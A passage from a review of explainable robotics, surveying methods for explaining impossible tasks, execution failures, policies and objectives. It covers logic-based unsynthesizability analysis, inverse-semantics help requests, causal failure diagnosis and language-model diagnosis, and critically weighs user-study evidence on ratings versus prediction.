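# Explaining robot failures and policies to users: what the methods cover and what they leave out

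## What a robot can explain, and to what end

Explainable robotics aims to make a robot's behaviour understandable to the people who use it, work beside it or have to fix it. It borrows from explainable artificial intelligence, where some of the best-known methods were first developed to explain classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Robots add a difficulty because they act over time. Each movement changes the situation in which the robot chooses the next one, so a user may want an explanation of a single movement, a morning's work, or a habit that recurs over weeks.

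People want explanations mainly when a robot surprises them. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) reports a survey in which volunteers read scenarios about a kitchen robot, rated their surprise on a five-point scale and said whether they would like an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of a "yes" by 3.3. Much of the case for explanations rests on the hope that they will help surprised users predict the robot's behavior better next time.

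### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels through an office building. Its map divides the floor into square cells, some of which are wet from mopping. It can get from the post room to room 12 along the front corridor, which takes six steps and crosses two wet cells, or along the back corridor, which takes ten steps and is dry. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and each wet cell adds a further penalty, *w*, because wheels slip on wet floors. The robot takes the route with the lower total penalty.

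In the field's standard vocabulary, the *state* is everything about the present moment that can affect the robot's choice: which cell it is in, which cells are wet, and whether the parcel is on board. An *action* is a single move, here a step into a neighbouring cell. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions from start to finish, so each of the two routes to room 12 is one trajectory. The *policy* is the rule, written or learned, that gives the robot's action in each state, including states it has never been in. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) distinguishes policies that fix one action per state from those that give each possible action a probability. The first kind is enough for the delivery robot.

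The *objective*, or reward function, is the scoring of outcomes that the robot acts to maximise. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, write it as a weighted sum of features, where a feature is some measurable property of what happens. The delivery robot has two features, and its objective fits on one line:

score of a route = −(number of steps) − *w* × (number of wet cells)

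The minus signs turn penalties into a score. The number *w* alone determines how cautious this robot is about water. The short route scores higher when *w* is below 2, and the long route scores higher when *w* is above 2.

A robot's policy is easy to confuse with its objective because the policy results from maximising the objective in a particular building. If the company moves to a new building, the right action in each cell changes, but *w* stays the same. Inferring the objective from behaviour is harder than deriving behaviour from the objective. A colleague who sees the robot only on dry days learns nothing about *w*, because every value of *w* produces the same route on those days. Huang and colleagues give a similar example of a self-driving car, which on an empty highway keeps to its lane at the speed limit however it trades efficiency against distance from other cars.

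Some robots have no *w* that anyone could read out. Huang and colleagues assume that most robots act to maximise a reward, either written by a designer or learned by the robot. A vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions, has a policy, but its designers may not have written any score for wet floors into it.

### Four possible answers

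Suppose the parcel for room 12 is late and the office manager asks the robot about it. The robot could give a *failure explanation*, such as "The fire door on the back corridor was shut, so I could not get through." This kind of explanation accounts for a task that went wrong or a request that the robot could never have carried out, such as a delivery to a floor with no lift. The robot could instead recount its morning: four deliveries, two of them by the back corridor, and a three-minute wait at the fire door. Turning a record of the robot's actions into a narrative like this is called *verbalisation*. A *policy summary* goes beyond the record and describes how the robot acts across many situations, for instance "When the front corridor is wet, I use the back one." The robot could also state its trade-off: "I count a wet cell as three extra steps."

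The failure explanation covers one past event, and the narrative covers several. The policy summary and the trade-off both help the manager predict what the robot will do tomorrow, but the predictions can differ. If the cleaner mops only one cell of the front corridor tomorrow, the summary suggests that the robot will take the back route. The trade-off suggests the front route, because six steps plus three for the mopped cell make nine, against ten for the back route. The summary misleads the manager about this new case, even though it fairly described the days it covered. The trade-off gives the right answer, but the manager has to know the floor plan and do the sum.

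A delivery can also puzzle a user when nothing has failed. The parcel may be late because the robot's objective required a longer route. A narrative would record the detour and a search for faults would find none, but only the value of *w* accounts for the robot's choice of route.

In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 online participants short videos and written reports of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions. The largest category, at 21.4%, was about details of execution, such as what the robot had put in the salad, and a good verbalisation would answer many of these. Why-questions, on which most research in explainable robotics concentrates, made up 9.8%, and participants gave them the second-lowest average importance of the twelve categories. They gave the highest to questions about what the robot would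 do if something went wrong and how it makes sure that it acts correctly, which made up only 6.1% of the total.

A what-if question is in effect a request for a prediction, which a policy summary or a statement of the objective might supply. Hardly anyone asked directly about trade-offs. The closest were 19 questions about how the robot decides which task comes first. Only 50 questions were about the details of a failure or the reasons for one, but that count is a poor measure of demand, because the videos showed robots completing their tasks and only a few of the written reports mentioned a mishap.

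### Where the grouping comes from

The division into failures, experiences, policies and objectives follows a footnote in the 2017 paper by Huang and colleagues. They list three lines of earlier work on transparent robots: explaining failure modes, verbalising experiences and explaining policies. Their own aim, communicating the robot's objective, is the fourth category.

The footnote cites two quite different works on failure modes. *Explaining Impossible High-Level Robot Behaviors* (Raman and Kress-Gazit, 2013) deals with tasks that no control program could carry out, and presents software that shows the user which parts of the instructions are responsible. *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (Tellex, Knepper and colleagues, 2014) deals with robots that get stuck while assembling furniture. These robots ask a person for a specific remedy, such as handing over the white table leg that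 is on the black table, but give no reasons.

The two works on verbalisation come from one group. In *Verbalization*, Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016) introduced the term for how a robot converts its own experience into language, and they applied it to a mobile robot's routes through their university buildings. In *Dynamic generation and refinement of robot verbalization*, Perera, Selvaraj and colleagues (2016) wanted the robot to answer spoken or written questions about those routes, so that nobody would have to read execution logs. The footnote's only entry on policies is Hayes and Shah (2017), *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*. Their algorithms describe a robot's policy and answer both general and targeted questions from the people working with it.

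Huang and colleagues begin with the example of a passenger in a self-driving car that brakes sharply to merge behind another vehicle. A passenger who knows that the car prioritizes safety far above speed expects the braking, but one who doesn't may be frightened. The researchers had a simulated car select examples of its driving from which people could infer its priorities, and they tested this approach on volunteers. For their purpose, users need only a qualitative sense of the trade-offs, not an equation or its exact weights.

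The 2017 grouping comes from a footnote, which is a thin basis for a taxonomy, and there are other ways to divide the field. Saulières, who reviews more than 250 papers on systems trained by reinforcement learning (learning a policy from numerical rewards), reports that researchers have not agreed on a taxonomy. He sorts methods by whether they explain a policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a single action. Under his scheme, a narrative of the morning and an account of one failed delivery could fall into the same category, and the objective has no category of its own. The 2017 grouping is less systematic, but it separates what a user would hear as different answers and treats the objective as something a robot might communicate in its own right.

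### Prediction, correction and ratings

Wachowiak and colleagues collect four reasons from the literature for having robots explain themselves: users predict the robot better, they trust it to the right degree, people and robots work better as a team, and the robot makes a better impression. Sorting such benefits by how an experimenter would check them helps in judging the evidence.

To test *prediction*, the experimenter presents a situation that the person has not yet seen and asks what the robot will do. For the delivery robot, the experimenter could provide a new floor plan with three wet cells and ask the person to draw the route. Huang and colleagues showed people four candidate trajectories and asked which one matched the car's driving style. Greater stated confidence raised the score for a right answer and lowered it for a wrong one.

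*Correction* means that the person can get a robot that has gone wrong to do the right thing, by rewording an instruction, clearing an obstacle or changing a weight. The natural measures are success and time taken. Tellex and colleagues measured how quickly and accurately people helped their furniture robots, and separately recorded what people thought of the robots. Specific requests improved both people's help and their opinions of the robots. Hayes and Shah write of helping non-experts diagnose faults, which is a more modest goal because a correctly diagnosed fault still has to be repaired.

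*Ratings* are questionnaire answers about whether an explanation was satisfying, whether it seemed complete, and whether the person trusts the robot. They are easy to collect, and some studies collect nothing else. Young, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, built a four-legged guide robot that speaks phrases of at most eight words about obstacles and, in some conditions, about its planned path. Twelve people followed it along a hallway, two of them blind or visually impaired and ten sighted and wearing eye masks. After each run they rated 14 statements about trust and seven about the explanations. Satisfaction and trust rose together, and phrases that combined obstacles with the planned path generally did best when the robot did not speak too often. Participants rated predictability, among other qualities, but nobody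 had to say which way the robot would turn next. The correlation is therefore between two sets of opinions from the same people, and the study does not show whether any of them could have anticipated a turn.

Users' ratings of explanations were a poor guide to how well they understood the system in studies that measured both. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants saw explanations of varying correctness and then tried to predict an AI system's decisions. Their answers to five rating questions correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but weakly with the accuracy of their predictions (0.24 or less). The ratings tracked accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct and people were predicting well, so they would have given a designer the least warning when the explanations were wrong.

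One reason is that an explanation can please users without informing them. "I chose the best route for your parcel" sounds considerate but is compatible with every value of *w*. Researchers call such statements placebic. Those in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) mostly restated facts from the participants' instructions, and the study warns against relying on subjective measures without objective ones. Its participants knew neither machine learning nor the subject matter, and there is some evidence that experts' ratings are more useful. But most users of robots in homes and offices are inexperienced. An explanation may also seem informative but be unfaithful, meaning that it names factors that played no part in the robot's choice.

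Ratings can also err in the other direction. If *w* is very low, a manager who sends glassware across the building has good reason to trust the robot less after learning this. An explanation that lowered the manager's trust would have succeeded, but it would score badly on a questionnaire where more trust counts as better.

Users may be able to correct a robot without being able to predict it, or the reverse, because the two tasks require different knowledge. Someone who hears "please open the fire door" can open it and get the parcel moving again without learning how the robot treats wet floors. A manager who has watched the robot for a month may foresee every detour by the back corridor without knowing how to stop them. The cause could be a high *w* or a sensor that mistakes floor polish for water. Both faults produce the same route on the days observed so far, so the manager can predict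 the detours without knowing which fault is present, but needs to know which it is to fix the robot. Lowering *w* would fix the first fault, but if the sensor is to blame, it would also send the robot through real puddles.

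## Explaining why a requested task cannot be done

Some requests are impossible from the start, and software can detect this before the robot moves. Suppose an office manager tells a delivery robot to take parcels to room 12, to stay out of the front corridor and never to pass the fire door on the back corridor. Each instruction makes sense alone, but together they leave no route to room 12. In a list of thirty instructions, the manager could easily miss the conflict. Raman and Kress-Gazit (2013) describe software that analyses such a list and highlights the sentences that cause the conflict.

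### From English sentences to a controller

The analysis is part of LTLMoP, an open-source toolkit for programming robots. The user supplies a map divided into regions and a specification in structured English, which allows only certain sentence patterns, such as "If you are sensing person then do not kitchen". The toolkit translates each sentence into linear temporal logic, which adds "next", "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. "Always not porch" keeps the robot out of the porch at every step. "Visit porch" becomes "always eventually porch", which means the robot must keep returning to the porch for as long as it runs. The toolkit also adds rules from the map that let the robot move only between neighbouring regions.

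The whole specification then has the form

assumptions about the environment ⇒ required behaviour of the robot

where the arrow means "if the left side holds, so must the right". Each side can state how things start, what must hold at every step and what must happen again and again. The environment's side concerns whatever the robot senses but does not control, such as whether a person is in the room. The robot's side concerns its location and its actions.

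Next, a program tries to synthesise a controller, a policy that meets the requirements whatever the sensor readings, provided that the assumptions hold. The program treats the problem as a game in which, at each step, the environment picks the sensor readings and the robot picks its move. The robot loses if it runs out of legal moves or if some goal stays out of reach forever. If the program finds no winning controller, none exists, and the specification is *unsynthesizable*.

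A specification is *unsatisfiable* if the robot cannot succeed whatever happens around it, as when it is told both "Always not porch" and "Visit porch". A specification is *unrealizable* if the environment can prevent the robot from succeeding, though it might succeed in other circumstances. For example, the task of patrolling every room is unrealizable if someone can shut a door and cut off part of the building. Users need to know which problem they have because the remedies differ. Contradictory instructions have to change, but the patrol specification may only need an added assumption that the door stays open.

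To find the cause, the software examines the two sides of the specification separately. It looks for contradictions in the starting conditions, then checks whether any first move is legal and whether each goal is compatible with the rules. To find conflicts that appear only after several steps, it removes all the goals, puts them back one at a time, and identifies the goal at which synthesis first fails as the cause. It then highlights the matching English sentences in the editor. These checks cover every case in which the robot's requirements are impossible.

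The assumptions need checking too, because an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. If a user mistakenly writes that a whistle both sounds and does not sound, every controller satisfies the specification. Synthesis then succeeds, but the robot may stand in the porch indefinitely. The software warns the user when it produces a controller that does nothing.

### Playing the robot

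Highlighting sentences shows the user where to look, but the user may still not see how those sentences lead to failure. Raman and Kress-Gazit's main example is a robot that plays hide and seek in a house. It starts by counting in the porch. When it hears a whistle, which means the other player has hidden, it switches from counting to seeking. After finding the player, it goes to hide, and once the player finds it, it counts again. A separate rule forbids hiding and counting at the same time.

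No controller can satisfy this specification, because the user forgot to rule out the robot finding the other player while it is still counting. If that happens, the rules require the robot to start hiding. Only a whistle lets it stop counting, so it would have to hide and count at the same time.

When synthesis fails, the software can construct a *counterstrategy*, which is a way of choosing sensor readings at each step so that no robot can carry out the task. LTLMoP turns the counterstrategy into a game in which the user plays the robot. The software sets the sensor readings, and the user then clicks on a region of the map or switches the robot's actions on and off. Forbidden regions appear in black. The hide-and-seek game ends before the user can do anything. The sensors report that the robot has found the other player, and the screen shows "Checkmate: no possible system moves". Raman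 and Kress-Gazit call a state with no legal moves a *deadlock*.

In a *livelock*, the robot can keep moving forever but never reaches its goal. In another of their examples, a robot starts on the deck of a house and must keep visiting the porch. It can get there through the kitchen, or through the bedroom and then the living room. It may not enter the kitchen when it senses a person, or the living room when it senses fire, and the user has assumed that it never senses both at once. The software first reports a person, which blocks the kitchen. If the user moves the robot to the bedroom, the person disappears and a fire blocks the living room. If the user moves it back to the deck, the person returns. After a few moves, the user should see that this can go on indefinitely.

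The hide-and-seek specification becomes achievable once the user adds three assumptions. One is that nobody finds anybody while the robot is counting, which a human player would take for granted. The guarantee then covers only environments in which the assumptions are true. "Unrealizable" is also a worst-case verdict. A door that nobody has shut in ten years still makes a patrol unrealizable if the specification allows someone to shut it. The game shows how the task could fail, but not how likely that is.

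Raman and Kress-Gazit illustrate the highlighting and the game with examples, and did not test either with users.

### Narrowing the blame

The 2013 software often highlights requirements that don't contribute to the failure. For example, a robot might have to reach the far end of a hallway, stay out of one region on the way whenever it senses a person, and keep its camera on. The software correctly identifies the goal that fails, but it also highlights every rule, including the one about the camera. Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014), in *Unsynthesizable Cores*, reduce the explanation to a *minimal core*, a set of requirements that no controller can meet under the given assumptions, but that becomes achievable if the user drops any one of them. The camera rule is not in the core because the other requirements still cannot be met without it.

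One way to find a core is to remove the rules one at a time, rerunning synthesis after each removal. The software discards a rule if the task is still impossible without it, and otherwise puts the rule back. The rules that remain form a minimal core. This method always works, but it takes one synthesis run per rule, which can be slow for a long specification.

A usually faster method is to write out the rules for a fixed number of time steps as one long formula and give it to a standard logic solver, which returns a small set of contradictory clauses. In Raman and Kress-Gazit's examples, most of the solver's calls took under a millisecond. Choosing the number of steps is difficult. In one example, a robot starts in a hospital kitchen and must patrol room r3 but avoid the west hall, which is the only way there. If the formula covers three steps or fewer, the solver identifies only the map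 as the cause, because the robot could not reach r3 that quickly even if it were allowed to use the hall. That answer is logically correct but doesn't help a user who wants to know which instruction to change. Raman and Kress-Gazit used 15 steps for most examples and left how to choose the right number as an open problem.

A task can also have more than one minimal core, and which one the user sees depends on the order in which the software tests the rules. Suppose the delivery robot must take a parcel upstairs, but the manager has told it never to use the lift and never to enter the upper floor. Either ban alone makes the delivery impossible. If the software reports only the ban on the upper floor, the manager may remove that ban and find that the robot still cannot make the delivery. A minimal core gives only one sufficient reason for the failure, so the user may have to run the analysis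 again to find the next.

The cores also improve the game. When the instructions are "Follow me" and "Avoid the kitchen", a user who tries to follow the person into the kitchen now sees which sentence forbids the move. The evidence is again worked examples, in which the software highlights fewer sentences than before. This should make a long specification easier to repair, but nobody measured how much time it saves or how much confusion it prevents.

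### Instructions in ordinary language

Structured English still requires users to learn which sentences the toolkit accepts and, to some extent, how the underlying logic works. In *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Raman, Lignos and colleagues (2013) let users give instructions in ordinary language instead. Their system builds a controller if it can and otherwise gives a short reason for the failure, also in ordinary language. They illustrate it with a robot assistant in a hospital.

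A longer journal version by Lignos, Raman and colleagues, *Provably correct reactive control from natural language*, explains how the system links logical formulas to the user's words. "Go to the hallway" becomes three formulas: the robot has not yet visited the hallway, it remembers a visit once it happens, and it must eventually have such a memory. The user never mentioned a memory, so an error message about one would confuse them. The system therefore records which words produced each formula, so that it can trace any formula involved in the conflict back to the instruction, even if the instruction only implied it.

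Lignos and colleagues ran a user study to test how well their system understood language, in which inexperienced people gave commands to a simulated search-and-rescue robot. They again offer only the hospital example for the explanations of impossible tasks.

Even when the reason is clear, the user must still work out how to repair the specification. In *Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction*, by Boteanu, Arkin and colleagues (2017), the robot works out which assumptions about its surroundings would make the task possible and asks the user to confirm or reject them, in questions that refer to particular objects. The patrol robot, for example, could ask whether the door will stay open. The core-finding software could not suggest this, because it treats assumptions as fixed and looks for faults only in the robot's requirements. *Resolving Ambiguity via Dialogue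 to Correct Unsynthesizable Controllers for Free-Flying Robots* (2023) also uses dialogue for the same kind of problem, on the grounds that people who work with a robot should not need to be fluent in its verification software.

### Facts the user does not know

A core consists of the user's own requirements, so it helps someone who has written contradictory or overly strict instructions. Often, though, the instructions are fine and the user doesn't know something about the building or the robot. *Why Can't You Do That HAL?* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019) addresses this case for classical planning problems, where a model lists the facts that describe a situation, the actions available, what each action requires and changes, and the goal. A problem is unsolvable if no sequence of actions leads from the starting situation to the goal.

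In one example, a rover must collect a rock sample and a soil sample. It reports that it can't, and the mission controller asks why it doesn't take the rock from point P4 and the soil from P7. That plan works on the controller's map, which is less detailed than the rover's and doesn't show that the ground near P4 is too rocky to cross.

The method represents the controller's possible misunderstandings by deleting kinds of facts from the rover's model, such as which paths it can cross. Deleting a fact also deletes any requirement that mentions it, so a simplified model allows at least as many plans as the full one. The software starts from the simplest models in which the task looks possible and searches for the set of facts that takes the least effort to explain and, when restored, makes the task impossible in all of them. It therefore does not need to know exactly which facts the controller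 lacks. Here the set contains only the facts about which paths the rover can cross.

These facts may still not make the problem obvious, so the software also looks for a necessary step that the rover cannot complete. Because an unsolvable problem has no plans from which to extract such steps, the software goes back to a slightly simpler model that has plans and lists *landmarks*, conditions that every successful plan must meet at some point. It then tests them in order against the more detailed model and reports the first that fails. The controller learns that the rover cannot cross some paths and therefore can never reach P4.

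In both parts of the user study, participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk read a dialogue in which Bob proposes a plan for moving a package, Alice suggests an alternative, and Bob has to explain why it won't work. They then chose among explanations. In the first part, 37 of the 39 people who passed a control question preferred an explanation that named the unreachable landmark, with or without one example of a failed plan, to a list of three failed plans. In the second part, about three quarters of 60 people preferred an explanation that named the landmark to one that gave only a single failed plan, and 44% wanted the explanation to include both.

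The study supports naming the obstacle instead of listing failures. But it measured preferences, and the earlier evidence on ratings suggests that these may not reflect understanding. Participants did not have to say whether a different alternative would work, and both speakers in the dialogue were human.

Sreedharan and colleagues also measured how long the explanations took to compute and how long they were. Average computing times ranged from 8 seconds to 34 minutes across eight standard types of planning problem. They estimated the length of an explanation by counting the places where its facts appear in the model. For a block-stacking problem, this count averaged 11.6, against 30.2 for explaining the whole model. For two of the hardest problem types, the explanations were only slightly shorter than explaining the whole model, with counts of 60.8 against 66.2 and 842.8 against 881.2.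 When many facts combine to make a task impossible, even the shortest explanation may be too long for anyone to follow.

An earlier version, *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019), tested how much it matters whether the software knows which facts a user lacks. Each simulated user lacked a random set of facts, and the software was either told which ones or had to allow for at least twice as many missing facts. The average cost of the explanations was the same under both conditions in four of five problem types, and slightly higher in the fifth when the software wasn't told. This is encouraging for robots that serve many people, although real users may also hold false beliefs.

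### Showing the attempt

A robot can also show without words that it cannot do a task. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, consider a robot arm that tries to lift a cup too heavy for it. This is a borderline case for this section, because the robot has to reach for the cup before it can show the problem. If it just stops with its gripper on the cup, an onlooker may not know what it was trying to do or whether its software has crashed.

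Their solution is to have the rest of the body act out the movement that the gripper cannot make. The gripper stays on the cup while the elbow rises. To find such a motion automatically, the software compares the movement of the elbow, the shoulder and the robot's base with the movement that the gripper should have made. For each of these body points it computes

match = |*v*| × |*g*| × (cos *θ*)^*k*

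where *v* is the movement of the body point, *g* is the gripper's missing movement and *θ* is the angle between them. Large movements in the right direction score highest, and a larger *k* makes direction matter more. The software looks for a smooth motion with a high total score that keeps the gripper in place and avoids collisions. This takes between half a second and a few seconds.

Imitating the joint positions of a successful lift worked less well. The elbow went down, as it would have in a real lift, so the imitation was more accurate but also more confusing.

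After two preliminary studies of 60 people each, on speed and repetition, Kwon and colleagues showed 120 online participants videos of a simulated robot attempting five tasks, including pushing an immovable shelf and opening a locked cabinet. Half the participants saw the new motions, and the other half saw the robot approach the point of failure three times, backing off between attempts. With the new motions, 95% picked the correct goal, compared with 60% with the repeated failures. The benefit was largest for the pushing tasks, where touching a shelf reveals little about the robot's goal, while a hand closing on a cup already suggests lifting.

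People also became better at identifying the cause. The correct cause's average rank among five candidates improved from 3.02 to 1.98. Another candidate, that the robot was not strong enough, was also plausible, and the method is not designed to distinguish a heavy cup from a weak arm. Participants trusted the robot more and were more willing to help it when they compared the two kinds of motion.

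This is better evidence than a preference because participants had to work out the goal and the cause themselves. Kwon and colleagues hoped that understanding the cause would also help people judge what else the robot can and cannot do, but they did not test that. A test could ask participants who saw the arm strain to lift a full cup whether it could lift a half-full one. The method covers only tasks in which the gripper gets stuck on its way to a target, so it cannot show that the robot failed to grasp or detect an object.

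### What the analysis depends on

The logical methods need a formal description of the task and a map or model of the world, and they can only find causes in that description. In an earlier conference paper, *Automated Feedback For Unachievable High-Level Robot Behaviors*, Raman and Kress-Gazit treat each basic statement, such as "I sense a person", as the yes-or-no output of a component whose inner workings are not modeled in the logic. If a sensor mistakes a coat stand for a person, the analysis can explain why a person would block the route but cannot identify the sensor's mistake.

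The map is also a simplification. A controller that is correct for a set of neighbouring regions can fail on a real floor, where the robot takes time to cross a room and may sense something halfway. *Explaining Unsynthesizability of High-Level Robot Behaviors*, a doctoral dissertation from the same line of work, treats such mismatches between the model and continuous movement as a separate source of failure. Some systems reason about movement more directly. In *Failure Explanation in Privacy-Sensitive Contexts*, Li, Siva and colleagues combine a motion planner that can prove that no path exists with software that recognises where people are and whether their privacy is at stake. They tested the system in a simulated medical environment. Failures that arise only during execution, such as a dropped parcel, need other methods.

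When the task is possible, these methods explain little about how the robot will do it. If both corridors are open, a specification that requires only delivery to room 12 permits either route, and analyzing whether the task is possible does not show which one the robot will take. Rules in a specification are also absolute. The software can identify "Never enter a wet cell" as the reason a delivery is impossible, but a penalty of *w* for each wet cell never makes a delivery impossible, however large *w* is.

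Sreedharan and colleagues suggest extending their method to problems that have solutions, but only ones whose total penalty is too high. Suppose the back corridor is shut and the delivery robot refuses any route with a total penalty above 15. The front corridor's penalty is 6 for its steps plus 2*w* for its two wet cells, so the robot will refuse it if *w* is above 4.5. A manager who knew the limit and the floor plan could infer from a refusal that *w* was above 4.5, but not whether it was 5 or 500.

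## Finding and stating the cause of a failure during a task

Even when its task is possible and its plan is sound, a delivery robot can arrive at room 12 with an empty tray. To explain what happened, it has to detect that the parcel is gone, find the cause, and put that cause into words. These steps call for different methods.

### Asking for the right table leg

The furniture-building robots in *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* could detect failures easily because a motion-capture system tracked every robot, person and furniture part in the room. The software turned those positions into true-or-false facts, such as whether a robot was holding a particular leg. Each of the 48 steps for building a small IKEA table had a set of facts that must be true before it and a set that must be true after it. If a robot tried to pick up a leg and "holding the leg" was still false afterwards, the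 software paused the assembly. The table took about ten minutes to build without failures, but in the experiments something failed about every two minutes.

The researchers gave the robots a model of what a person could do to make a missing fact true, and the robots ask for that action without looking for the cause of the failure. The hard part is wording the request. Suppose a robot needs the white leg on the black table, and another white leg is lying on the floor. "Give me the white leg" fits both. A program that scores sentences only by how well they match the wanted action will still choose this short request, because each extra phrase might not match and can only lower the score.

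Tellex and colleagues therefore had the software estimate how a listener would understand each sentence. They took a model that was built for following people's commands, which gives the probability that a phrase matches a particular object, place or action, and ran it in reverse. They call this *inverse semantics*. The score of a candidate sentence Λ is

score(Λ) = (sum of p(Φ | Γ, Λ, M) over readings Γ with the wanted action) ÷ (sum of p(Φ | Γ′, Λ, M) over all readings Γ′)

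Here M is the robot's model of its surroundings. A reading, Γ, pairs each phrase with something in the room and the whole sentence with an action. Φ is the statement that all these pairings are correct. The score is the probability that the listener will take the sentence to mean the action the robot needs. The score follows from Bayes' rule, assuming every reading is equally likely before the listener considers whether the words fit.

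Suppose "the white leg" matches each of the two legs with probability 0.9, while "the white leg that is on the black table" matches the intended leg with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.1. The simple method picks the short phrase because 0.9 is more than 0.8. With the formula, the short phrase scores 0.9 ÷ 1.8 = 0.5 and the long one 0.8 ÷ 0.9 = 0.89, so the robot uses the long one. Going through every reading is slow, so the software applies the formula only to a shortlist of sentences that scored well under the simple method.

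In an online test, people saw a picture of a scene with a request and chose which of five videos showed the requested action. With "Help me", they chose the right video 21% of the time, no better than guessing. Fixed templates such as "Please hand me part 2" reached 47%, the simple score 52.3% and inverse semantics 64.3%. Requests that the researchers wrote by hand reached 94%. Many people confused the leg "near" the table with the leg "under" it, and the program did not have the phrase "next to", which might have helped.

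Tellex and colleagues also had 16 people work on an assembly task of their own while the robots built furniture nearby and asked for help. Half of them heard only "Please help me". The other half heard the specific requests, and 77.6% of their interventions were free of errors, against 57.1% for the first group. They were also faster on requests that didn't involve handing over a part (25.1 seconds against 33.3) and met more of the requests within a minute (80% against 70.3%), but neither difference was statistically significant. The experimenters had to step in 19 times to prevent damage and 15 times because the software was stuck in a loop. The robots had no way to ask a participant to fix these failures.

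Even when the robot asks specifically for the leg, the person who hands it over does not know whether the robot couldn't reach it or dropped it because its gripper is worn. If the gripper is worn, the robot will soon need help again.

### Searching for the nearest success

*Why did I fail?* (Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro, 2022) finds the cause of a failure by comparing the failed attempt with the most similar attempt that would probably have worked. The difference between the two is the explanation. The paper's main example is a robot that drops one small cube onto another.

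The experimenter first lists the variables that might matter: how far off-centre the upper cube is in each direction, how high the robot drops it from, the colours of both cubes, and whether the upper cube stays on. A simulator then runs 20,000 drops with random positions, heights and colours. Because the values are random, an association between height and falling cannot be due to a hidden third factor. From the results, the software learns a *causal Bayesian network*, a diagram of which variables affect which, with a table of the probability of success for each combination of values. In this network, position and height affect the outcome, but colour doesn't.

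When a real attempt fails, the software looks up the attempt's position and height in the table. It then checks combinations one change away from the failed attempt, then two changes away, and so on, until it finds one with a predicted success rate above 80%. In one example, the robot dropped the cube from 5 centimetres, 1.5 centimetres off-centre, which gave it a 58% chance of staying on. A slightly lower drop would have raised the chance to 91%, so the explanation is "The upper cube was stacked too high." But a drop closer to the centre would also have been enough, and the software reports only the first solution it finds. Minimal cores for impossible tasks have the same limitation.

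Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro checked the network against 180 real drops on each of two robots. The predicted success rates agreed with the real ones to about 70%, and to 72% in a second experiment where a robot dropped a tennis ball into bowls, plates and glasses. These figures measure how well the simulation matches reality. Nobody checked the explanations against known causes or showed them to users. The match was worst for high drops, where the real cubes began to fall off at around 2 or 3.5 centimetres, lower than the simulation predicted. The "slightly lower drop" in the example means a height between 3.2 and 4.5 centimetres, so a real robot that acted on the explanation might well fail again.

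The method also explains less about the particular event than it may seem to. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) sorts explanation methods by a "ladder" of causal reasoning, whose rungs are noticing regularities, predicting the effects of actions, and imagining how a past event could have gone differently. It places this method on the middle rung. The network predicts what usually happens to cubes when a robot drops them from a given height, but not what would have happened to this cube. If someone bumped the table, the search would still give the position or the height as the cause, because the network has no variable for the bump.

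On the other hand, the training data are easy to collect, because the simulator only needs to record whether each attempt succeeded. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro point out that to learn six causes, an earlier system needed 2,100 moments labelled with the cause of failure. A success model can also be useful before anything goes wrong, and the follow-up, *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* (2022), covers that use.

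### Questioning a language model about the record

The causal method needs a new list of variables and a new simulation for each kind of action. A robot that boils water has to pick up a pot, fill it, carry it and turn on a burner, and each of these steps can go wrong in many ways. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) avoids listing the causes by using a large language model, GPT-4, to diagnose the failure. The model works from a written record of the task, so the software first has to turn the robot's sensor data into text.

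The summary of the robot's task has three levels of detail. The most detailed level describes the objects present, their states and arrangement, and any sounds. The middle level keeps only the moments when something changed, a sound started or stopped, or the robot finished a subgoal. The top level keeps only the situation at the end of each subgoal.

In one simulated example, the robot drops a pot of water on the way to the stove. For each subgoal in turn, the software asks the language model whether the robot achieved it. The model answers yes for filling the pot and picking it up, but no for putting it on the burner, because the gripper is empty by then. The software then gives the model the middle-level record up to that point and asks what caused the failure. The record includes the sound of something dropping eight seconds earlier, so the model can answer that the robot dropped the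 pot on the way. If the robot achieves every subgoal and the task still fails, the software asks what is wrong with the plan. In one such case, the robot put the pot on the fourth burner and turned on the second.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on 100 simulated failures and 30 real ones, which they recorded while a person steered a robot arm in a toy kitchen. In the simulation, where the software received the true identity and state of every object, human judges rated 88.4% of its explanations of execution failures and 84.2% of its explanations of faulty plans as correct and informative. With real cameras and a microphone, the figures were 68.8% and 78.6%. Without sound, the real-world figure for execution failures fell to 50%. There were so few real recordings that a single explanation changes these real-world percentages by six or seven points.

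The explanations also helped the robot recover. After simulated execution failures, the robot completed 79.1% of the tasks when a language model used the explanation to write a new plan, compared with 41.9% without the explanation. In one case, a cup was already in the coffee machine where the robot was supposed to put a mug. With the explanation, the model wrote a plan that moved the cup out of the way, whereas without it the model repeated the old plan. Liu and colleagues mention earlier work in which explanations helped non-experts assist a robot, but they did not test their own explanations with human helpers. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024), which is mainly about narrating a robot's experience, later used REFLECT as its baseline for explaining failures.

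The written record limits what the language model can diagnose. An entry such as "mug near coffee machine" is true whether the gripper missed the mug by a millimetre or by several centimetres. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less effective for failures of fine control, and that it assumes nothing in the room moves unless the robot moves it.

### Models that learn from failures

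Newer systems give the images directly to a vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text. General-purpose models are trained on few robot failures, so researchers fine-tune them by continuing their training on examples of the task. But most robot datasets consist of successes, and collecting failures is slow and sometimes dangerous.

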